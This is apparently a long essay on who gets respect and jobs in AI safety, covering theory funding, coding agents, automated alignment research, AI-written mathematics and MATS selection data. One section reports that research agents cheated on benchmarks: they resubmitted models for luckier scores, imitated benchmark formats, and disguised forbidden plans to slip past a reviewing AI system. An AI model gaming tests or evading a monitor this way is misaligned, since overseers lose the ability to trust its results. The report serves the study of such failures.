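The contributor loves this kind of theoretical work but doesn't think it has much to do with aligning the AI that companies are building now. The contributor calls it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige. Insiders seldom play down the importance of their own achievements, so this view deserves more weight than similar remarks from people who run experiments.

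Another commenter doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He admitted that some subjects stay messy. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind of subject intelligence is, so the examples justify having some people look for a simple theory but don't show how many should.

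### Whom people respect

In the discussion under *What just happened?*, one commenter complained that people who had worked at the AI labs early on got much more respect than MIRI's employees. The commenter thought Scott Garrabrant more intelligent and lucid than the lab staff they had met, but said nobody was offering him podcasts and talks. They added that theorists who had turned down lab jobs on principle got no credit, because outsiders couldn't distinguish them from people who would never have received an offer.

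Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was surprised. He said that in his circle, having worked at an AI lab badly damages a person's reputation, especially if the work was on capabilities, while Garrabrant is very well respected. He would be much more likely to invite Garrabrant to a private event than someone from a lab. Another member of the circle avoids close friendships with lab employees and feels great affection for the theorists.

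Fame is a poor measure of respect. The first commenter had searched YouTube for both men and found a great many talks and interviews with Ngo, but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. However, Garrabrant's work is very technical, and another researcher whom the commenter had failed to find said that he disliked giving talks and had turned down many invitations.

Each account is probably right about a different group. One participant said that people around LessWrong and MIRI think badly of laboratory work unless someone gives a good reason for it, while in the larger professional community, laboratory employees seem to be the experts and have the money. Theory has therefore kept its prestige among some of the people who first valued it, but the field has grown mostly outside that group.

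### Money and posts

Ngo's case that funders undervalued theory rests mainly on grants made in 2017. By his count, Open Philanthropy gave almost $10 million to university groups that year and a much larger grant to OpenAI, while MIRI received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety. One of the funder's reasons for not giving MIRI more was that agent foundations had not won much support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers did not yet take the danger seriously. He adds that OpenAI's donors had pledged a billion dollars but, according to TechCrunch, gave only $133 million. If that is right, Open Philanthropy's grant made up more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received.

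A more recent case is the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which studies questions such as how agents can be made up of other agents. Jan Kulveit, one of its researchers, says that at a retreat in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It published none of them and continued working on theory. He thinks pursuing them would have made the group larger and its members richer and more famous. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2025.

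Another commenter estimated from public records that the group had received about $2 million in total. By comparison, MATS offered its roughly 120 participants in summer 2026 more than $3 million in stipends and computing budgets, mostly for empirical work. But Kulveit says that his group's funding has increased since the start of 2026 and that it is growing reasonably fast. He blames its earlier difficulties on the lack of credit for restraint, not on contempt for theory.

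Jobs for theorists are also scarce, since MIRI has closed its agent foundations team and MATS has few places for theory. But some prominent people have moved towards theory. Christiano left OpenAI to do theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center, spent some time in government, and has recently returned to theory. Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, also left OpenAI for the center. A commenter cited these moves as evidence against Ngo's view that safety researchers act out of a desire for power and prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a lab may give a person most of the prestige they want.

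Low pay and few posts don't prove that a subject is undervalued, because a subject with little to offer should get little money. One argument for spending more on theory doesn't require settling how much it has to offer. AI companies have commercial reasons to fix faults customers can see, so they will eventually pay for that work whether or not donors do. They have much less reason to pay for work on problems that are hard even to describe. Donors who fund work on the visible faults first may gain little and lose years in which people could have been thinking about the other problems.

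A critic replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution, so early work may still save valuable time. Even if the original argument succeeds, it favours neglected problems in general, so a donor who accepted it would still have to decide whether agent foundations was the best of them.

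## Coding agents and the value of engineering skill

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human help. Jones had appealed for engineers in 2021 because Anthropic was short of people to build its experiments. If agents can now build them, engineers may lose whatever prestige came from their scarcity.

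The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, but it is plausible. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%, and that Boris Cherny, the engineer who leads Claude Code, no longer wrote any of his own code. It is less clear how much more the engineers achieve. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought the newest model had roughly quadrupled their output, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

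Jones's pull-request test was whether an engineer could fix a serious bug in a major library with a few weeks' work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so it probably took no work away from engineers. But a working bug fix is now much weaker evidence of the submitter's skill.

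### Agents as alignment researchers

Getting software to work is only part of an empirical researcher's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could also invent the methods. Chen and Kirchner did the work at Anthropic, where Chen was a research fellow, and Wen is at Berkeley.

They chose ten faults that a model might show in ordinary use. Four concern honesty: giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), lying under pressure, making claims a supplied source does not support, and hiding uncertainty. Three concern manipulation and privacy: complying with a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak), following an instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection), and revealing personal information. The others are social bias, power seeking and reward hacking.

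For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and wrote the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the score and tried again. The agents could read and extend one another's work. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

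The agents had to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests, for each fault. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on the three benchmarks, which is the cube root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on all three scores 0.5. One that closes 90%, 60% and none has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

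For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly persisted when another AI system tried to provoke the fault in conversation. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. The choice of benchmarks, which people made, therefore mattered a great deal.

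### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method, which the team then implemented faithfully and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

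Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Under the scoring rule, an idea that works on four benchmarks but fails on the fifth scores zero, which makes a single attempt especially risky. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents took longer to outscore the researchers, 8.6 hours on average.

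A second experiment is less encouraging for people who hope to build careers on their ideas. The team started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the team could detect no benefit from the extra idea. Human ideas still helped both groups, because all the agents had read the same published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach from an existing paper.

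An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding processors, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those prices, agents can be worth using even if each of their ideas is no better than a researcher's. The agents were doing the work of MATS's iterators, the people safety teams had wanted most in 2024. However, the faults they worked on were ones that people already knew how to measure.

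Chen and colleagues also excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) because the agents had cheated. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing system. The team reported none of these methods, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder would need better supervision.

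The team also tried a task closer to the one a laboratory actually faces. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent had been working to improve its score on that same audit, which does not measure any other faults.

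### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given unfamiliar data. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

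The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, so even people who study AI research for a living underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

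The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents' own reviews had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of trying something else. They left more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

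Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own answers. In a run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

Both teams used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the task. Chen's agents had a number to raise and could check within the hour whether they had, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer and when an approach was hopeless. Research taste in choosing a training method may therefore matter little where a quick and reliable score exists, because an agent can try many methods. It matters much more in deciding what to measure and on questions that nobody can score.

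### Machine-written mathematics

Theorists' skills may not be any safer from automation than engineers' skills. Muehlhauser wanted recruits who could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached the gold-medal standard. These systems are now being used for research.

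On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The most famous result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If correct, it rules out zeros from a whole strip of the region where they might lie. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only from a sliver that keeps getting thinner.

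About 42% of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. MINT's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), a digest of AI research, explains that Lean establishes that a proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms, but a person must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If the statement accidentally includes a condition that nothing can satisfy, the proof will pass but the theorem will apply to nothing. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They saw little room for such a mistake in the zeta result, whose statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition.

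The other 58% need human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Zvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. OpenAI's account of how the model worked is also hard to test. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

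Some mathematicians are already convinced that their position has changed. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, thinks AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to nearly that of a top researcher within the year. Others have responded by arguing that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. One group, whose statement Terence Tao shared, asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and called its release of the solutions a display of power rather than scholarship. Mathematicians may well continue to respect people who understand a proof, even when a machine found it.

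Researchers in agent foundations have begun to use these tools. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes work by Duclaux and colleagues on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. They translated this theory into Lean and built an automated pipeline that writes the proof of cooperation for a given pair of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) has a Lean proof for every result. It settles several problems that an earlier paper by Critch and colleagues left open, and refutes one of that paper's examples. People can write Lean proofs by hand, so an AI system did not necessarily discover these results. The clearest case of an AI system contributing to the mathematics itself is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), about conflicts between a person's present and future selves. A participant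 in an extension of MATS wrote it with Ngo as mentor, and acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with the mathematics.

First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, argues that most research consists of working out what the question is, according to a February roundup by Anthropic (2026). This is especially true of agent foundations, which still has no agreed mathematical definition of an agent. A machine that proves theorems could save a theorist months once somebody has found the right definition, but it could also produce hundreds of correct theorems about the wrong one. Someone who contributed to a theory team mainly by proving hard things has reason to worry, as does an engineer who contributed mainly by writing code that runs.

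### What laboratories want from people

There is plenty of evidence about what machines can do, but little about how that affects whom people respect. Neither Chen nor Kirgis asked about respect. An agent's low hourly cost can reduce demand for a skill without lowering anyone's opinion of the people who have it.

Anthropic says that people have an advantage for now in "research taste and judgment", which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up. This fits a ranking the company describes among its own staff, in which beginners carry out tasks that others have specified, experienced people receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Agents have taken over much of the junior work first. If the ranking stays as it is, the remaining jobs will be the ones that already had the most prestige,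 but there may be fewer ways to work up to them.

Even research taste may not stay scarce. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the newest model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Choosing only wrong turns gave the models an advantage. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

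Employers still seemed to care whether people could build things. Safety teams wanted iterators most in late 2025, although most teams expected that to change as AI took over routine experiments. MATS still gave engineering real weight when it chose applicants in 2026, but one year's scoring formula can't show how preferences were changing.

Engineers may also remain in demand to review code written by other people and by machines. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. It now has Claude do some of the reviewing too, and estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which leaves the rest for people to find. Engineers need much the same experience as before to do this, but they use it to supervise, which is closer to management than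 to the building that many of them enjoyed.

The most direct testimony about esteem comes from an anonymous Anthropic employee quoted by the company. Work there used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague get a script running, and each favour created a little debt and a little mutual awareness. Claude is faster and creates no such debt. This is one person's impression, but such favours were one of the ordinary ways good engineers became known and appreciated. Agents could remove many of them even if a laboratory kept hiring as many engineers as before.

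## Who felt qualified to enter, before and after

Newcomers must decide whether to apply before anyone can assess their work, often with little guidance beyond what recruiters say they want. The table compares five such statements, from Muehlhauser's *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Soares's 2018 appeal on behalf of MIRI, Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours, Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, and the selection rules of MATS, which offers training rather than jobs.

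| Recruiter | Ability named | Credential | How to test oneself | Places open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2012 | Mathematics at the level of an olympiad medallist, plus unusual altruism and rationality | None required | Look at one's contest results | None yet, only a future team |
| MIRI (engineers), 2018 | Programming at the level of a high-end Google engineer | None required | No public test; talk to Shlegeris or apply to a workshop | About ten research posts over two years |
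| Olsson's guide, 2018 | Software engineering good enough for a Google interview; some posts also need machine learning | A technical degree or comparable experience | Rebuild known algorithms, for at least 200 hours | Posts at six organisations, number unstated |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Great software engineering, and being easy to get on with | None required | Ask whether one could fix a serious bug in a major library within a few weeks | Several kinds of engineering post, number unstated |
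| MATS (empirical track), summer 2026 | Research skill first, then technical skill, then soft skills | No single one, though references help | Tests that come after applying | About 120 across all tracks, for 2,200 applicants |

None of the five asked for a doctorate, not even the Singularity Institute, so AI safety did not start out restricted to academics. The clearer change is that people became more able to test whether they could do the work. In 2012, a thirty-year-old programmer was too old to enter the olympiad, and Muehlhauser thought mathematical ability was close to fixed anyway. In 2018, the same programmer could rebuild some well-known algorithms at home and see whether they worked.

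MATS has since moved some of its testing to after the initial application. For autumn 2026, applicants to its empirical track first submitted their background, short written answers and the names of two referees. According to MATS, only those who passed this stage then took one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill. Some mentors add their own test. MATS gives the example of one set by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, which takes about 12 hours. People may learn a lot about themselves from 12 hours of research, but they have to apply before they can take the test.

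### What newcomers wrote

In 2012 LessWrong readers mostly argued about whether the institute had chosen the right standard. Several olympiad medallists commented, three of them to say how often companies had contacted them, but none asked how to join the team. Some other readers were apologetic about taking part. One began a suggestion with "I'm going to open my clueless mouth again", and another ended a comment by noting that they were not a mathematician.

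Even Christiano played down his medal, saying that in most nearby possible worlds, people like him didn't have one. A reader asked what evidence he had for this, because in the reader's experience more capable people tended to have a lower opinion of themselves. The reader gave the example of a man at a party who said he wasn't much of a coder, and who left university the next semester to become chief technology officer of a highly technical start-up.

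The reader was sceptical of the institute's habit of asking people to email if they had done well on the Putnam, because many who had done well would put it down to luck and presumably wouldn't write. The reader suggested that the institute collect the names of everyone who might want to work on Friendly AI, "no matter how untalented", and judge for itself how able they were. Failing that, it could name a score above which people should definitely write, even if they thought they had just been lucky.

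This was a guess, and the reader gave no example of a good candidate who had stayed away. But it points to a real weakness in advertising for exceptional people. Applicants must first decide that they are exceptional, which is easier for people who overrate themselves.

Most of the questions under Jones's 2021 post were about the askers' own situations. An "average" software engineer with more than five years' experience asked how to become the kind of engineer Jones wanted. Someone from web and game development asked whether Anthropic would be interested in a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, and was told "Yes!" A third person, with a background in software, had been unable to choose between the scientist's route and the engineer's, but now leaned towards engineering because engineers seemed scarcer and the barrier to entry seemed lower.

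The contrast with 2012 is striking but not entirely fair, because the two pieces had different purposes. Jones was advertising jobs, and people reading a job advertisement naturally wonder whether they could get the job. Muehlhauser's post was part of a series, "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction", which explained what the institute could do with more money.

Around the time Jones's post appeared, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that a software developer probably couldn't help with the problem, but asked people in the field to confirm this. Someone replied with a link to the post. The exchange is the most direct evidence that an appeal for engineers reached someone who had ruled themselves out, though it doesn't show whether the user went on to apply.

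The developer who told Jones that they knew almost no machine learning had asked for help to "estimate how far I am from the bar". Jones answered that someone with the right mathematics would need a few months of study. The developer had meanwhile asked some friends about the post, and one of them decided to apply.

Other readers still felt shut out. One, a self-taught web programmer, had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. The programmer wrote that people in the field kept saying this was an emergency while implying that nobody could help without being "a 99th percentile programmer" who was in the right place at the right time and lived in the Bay Area. The programmer was surprised that Redwood hadn't expected to get 500 applications for its bootcamp.

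Some people faced obstacles unrelated to skill. Anthropic required its staff to work in person, though it would sponsor visas. One experienced engineer did not apply because they were raising a child and could only work part-time from home. A reader of Jones's post had been turned down for a research job at Anthropic five minutes earlier and decided to treat the post as the explanation. Others set up a chat group for people who had no place on Redwood's course but wanted to study its material.

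In April 2022 someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether any AI safety laboratory would hire self-taught machine-learning engineers. One person answered that Redwood, Anthropic and OpenAI's safety team already had, but that DeepMind had a reputation for caring more about credentials. A safety researcher at DeepMind replied that he didn't know where this reputation came from. He said that DeepMind's interviews tested skill and that it would be happy to hire a self-taught engineer, though probably not a self-taught research scientist.

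But he admitted that DeepMind couldn't interview everyone, so it might be rejecting self-taught people before they had a chance to show what they knew. If he recommended someone, DeepMind would interview them. Being able to learn the skills at home helps less if an applicant needs a contact inside the company to get an interview.

When another user asked what made a self-taught person worth interviewing, the researcher gave the example of Rahtz's account of reproducing OpenAI's paper, a kind of evidence that a stranger could also produce. He said the account would have earned Rahtz an interview at DeepMind and had provided most of the justification for an internship offer at Russell's centre in Berkeley.

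### What people think the field values

In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who worked in other areas. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* says that AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many eligible people saw the invitation.

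Respondents rated their agreement with statements that began "I think" on a five-point scale. Later they predicted how their community would answer, using statements that began "I think the community as a whole believes". AE Studio could then compare members' own views with what they believed other members thought.

Effective altruists and alignment researchers both believed that their community valued high intelligence more than it did. AE Studio estimates that the effective altruists overestimated this by a factor of about 2.5. A multiple is hard to interpret on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but the direction is clear. The effective altruists also underestimated how much others valued hard work, collaboration and skill with people, and AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports the same for alignment researchers.

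If the result is right, some people may be staying away because they think they aren't clever enough, even though their potential colleagues would care less about cleverness than they expect. AE Studio interprets the result as showing that members consider intelligence necessary but not sufficient, while assuming that everyone else considers it sufficient. Alternatively, respondents may have understated their own admiration for intelligence, because valuing brilliance above hard work sounds snobbish, and described it more honestly when asked about other people.

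The survey also can't show how many people stayed away, because everyone who took part was already involved. The effective altruists in it may not have been typical either. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone with access to a larger survey of the movement objected that its most active members ranked AI risk above animal welfare, while AE Studio's respondents did the opposite. AE Studio replied that the two surveys had asked different questions. The dispute concerned the same respondents, though it was not about intelligence.

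When alignment researchers described themselves in their own words, they mentioned high intelligence and mathematical ability, according to a summary that AE Studio had a language model write. Some complained that the emphasis on intelligence could lead the field to overlook creativity. Twelve years after the Singularity Institute asked for olympiad medallists, mathematical talent was still part of how these researchers saw themselves, though few of them did the kind of work the institute had wanted medallists for.

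They were much better at judging the standing of theory. As a group, they found evaluations and interpretability the most promising kinds of research and theoretical approaches the least promising, and they predicted this ranking accurately. A theorist who senses that most of the field expects little from theory is probably right, though people can think an approach unpromising without looking down on those who pursue it. AE Studio warns against concluding that theorists should all switch to interpretability, but it has an interest here because it expects its own preferred approaches to be classed as theory.

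MATS has asked its participants what obstacles they face to a career in alignment. Rocket and colleagues report that over 60% named their publication record at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme. In another MATS programme, the figure was 75%. Participants were less worried than before about finding mentors and collaborators, but more worried about funding. Although they had already passed a demanding selection, most still felt they lacked publications, which universities also look for.

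### Who applies and who gets in

Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. Among the effective altruists the ratio was about two to one.

MATS attracts a less male-dominated group. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women were 24% of applicants who stated their gender for the winter 2024–25 programme and 31% for summer 2026. In 2026, 7.0% of the women and 8.3% of the men passed the final selection. Women did slightly better than men in two of the four programmes and slightly worse in the other two, and the differences are small enough to be chance. If women are scarce among alignment researchers, MATS's final selection doesn't seem to be the main reason. Women may be more likely than men to be put off before applying, to leave afterwards, or not to answer surveys on LessWrong.

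Applicants to MATS have also become better qualified on paper. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share educated to doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% over four programmes, while the share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. (The commentary beside the table describes the opposite trend. The table also gives only 8% with doctorates in 2026, but that year's figures total 75%, so some data are probably missing.) Perhaps more people with doctorates now find the field respectable, or perhaps people without them have become less confident of getting in.

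A rejection from MATS is fairly weak evidence about a person's ability. MATS found that, across three programmes, all the information in the application combined explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the people they had accepted. Repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they passed the early stages more often. They may have improved or learned how to fill in the form well, or stronger candidates may have been more willing to apply again.

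### Whether entry became easier

Entry may have become easier because people could now meet the standard through practice instead of needing natural talent. Muehlhauser's approach favoured people whose talent somebody had noticed early. A commenter in 2012 said that doing well at olympiads nearly always required at least a middle-class family, and a relative or teacher who could recognise and direct the talent. Two of the commenter's university friends had won medals, and each had a parent who was a mathematics professor. Someone who learns to debug neural networks at twenty-eight depends less on having had that kind of family or early support.

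But they still need time and money. Olsson's guide advised readers to buy or rent processors for larger problems, and suggested applying for a grant if they had to leave their jobs to study and couldn't support themselves.

Entry also came to require less commitment to reducing AI risk. Muehlhauser feared that almost nobody on Earth met his criteria, mainly because he required a deep commitment to that goal. One reader found the claim terribly arrogant until they noticed that requirement. In 2018, MIRI still wanted people who took the problem seriously, and warned that its outlook might seem weird to them for months or years before it made sense. By 2021, an engineer who doubted the alignment problem could expect a friendly answer from Anthropic. Newcomers no longer have to promise to turn down every hedge fund offer, but commitment still matters, since MATS mentors rate participants on how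 well they fit the program's mission.

Another reading is that the standard moved from one rare talent to another. Christiano suggested in 2012 that "top 0.01%", or one person in 10,000, would describe the mathematicians the institute had in mind more precisely. The discouraged web programmer of 2021 thought that people in AI safety wanted one programmer in 100. Fewer than one person in 100 is a programmer, so this is fewer than one person in 10,000, a smaller group than Christiano's. Neither figure was an official requirement, and Olsson thought that most developers could make the move. But "high-end Google programmer" and "very, very good software engineers" also describe a small minority.

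Results from the coding test that MATS used support this reading. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who wasn't admitted between 70% and 78% of the time, depending on the programme. Among those admitted, the correlation between the score and mentors' later ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three successive programmes (1 would be a perfect positive correlation, and zero no correlation). With about 60 or 70 people in each group, all three results are consistent with zero. The test may have kept out weak programmers, but above that level it seems to have excluded people for lacking coding skill that made no difference to their research, much as olympiad results might have excluded good mathematicians.

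The third possibility is that people felt qualified because there were now jobs to apply for. In 2012 even a reader who met all of Muehlhauser's criteria had none. In 2018 MIRI counted four teams dedicated to technical alignment, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley. By that November MIRI had added only two research staff towards its target of ten (MIRI 2018). In summer 2026 MATS alone had room for about 120 people.

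This probably explains most of the growth in how many people came forward. Applications to MIRI's summer programme for mathematicians more than tripled between 2017 and 2018 although nobody had lowered the standard for theorists, so people would apply without an easier test. AI was also becoming famous, which would have brought in applicants whatever the recruiters said.

The number of places has grown, but a typical applicant who feels qualified is now more likely to be rejected. MIRI's programme took about one in six of its applicants in 2018, while MATS made offers to one in 18 in 2026. The two programmes differ in length and pay, and many more people know about MATS, so the lower rate doesn't prove that its standard is higher.

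The number of jobs also can't explain why newcomers began to ask how far they were from the standard. People can only ask this about a standard they think they might reach through work. Olsson and Jones gave them such a standard. On this point the first reading is the most convincing, even though the people who got the jobs were still exceptional.

### Mathematicians and philosophers

The change was bad for mathematicians who couldn't program. The scoring formula that MATS used for empirical research in 2026 shows how bad, if each mark runs from 0 to 1. Take a mathematician with full marks for research skill, mathematics and soft skills, but no engineering and no experience close to the mentors' work. Their score is

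0.50 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.52

An engineer with full marks for engineering and soft skills, none for mathematics, and only half marks for research skill in a directly relevant area would score

0.50 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.68

This is reasonable if the job is to run experiments on neural networks, and the mathematician could have chosen the theory track instead. But Muehlhauser would have been very interested in a person whose only strength was great mathematical ability. Fourteen years later, that person would lose out to a competent engineer with modest research ability in the largest part of the field's best-known training programme.

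Mathematicians of more ordinary talent had less to lose. In 2012 a young mathematician pointed out that new theories need a few people with creative ideas and many others who can understand those ideas and work out the details, and suggested that it might be much cheaper to accept more average mathematicians who met the other criteria. Hardly any organisation ever created such jobs for theorists. The equivalent jobs in empirical research went to people who could write code.

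Philosophers had never had a clear way in. When someone asked in 2012 how the institute could find philosophical talent, the best answer was that its staff probably hadn't worked on the problem very thoroughly. Muehlhauser's list included no philosophical olympiad and no score that a philosopher could use to decide whether to get in touch. The engineers' standards didn't fix this. A philosopher can apply to MATS for policy or theory, and two of Anthropic's 24 technical staff in 2021 had philosophy doctorates, but those two presumably also had to be good at technical work.

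In its 2018 appeal, MIRI offered to fund, or help find funding for, "any deep, good, and truly new ideas in alignment", even from people uninterested in its own agenda. A philosopher could have taken up this generous offer, but it left people to judge for themselves whether their ideas were deep, which is harder than judging whether a program runs.

More than 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary, a larger share than they had expected. Several asked for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Women were slightly less likely than men to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in computer science, mathematics, physics, engineering or a similar field.
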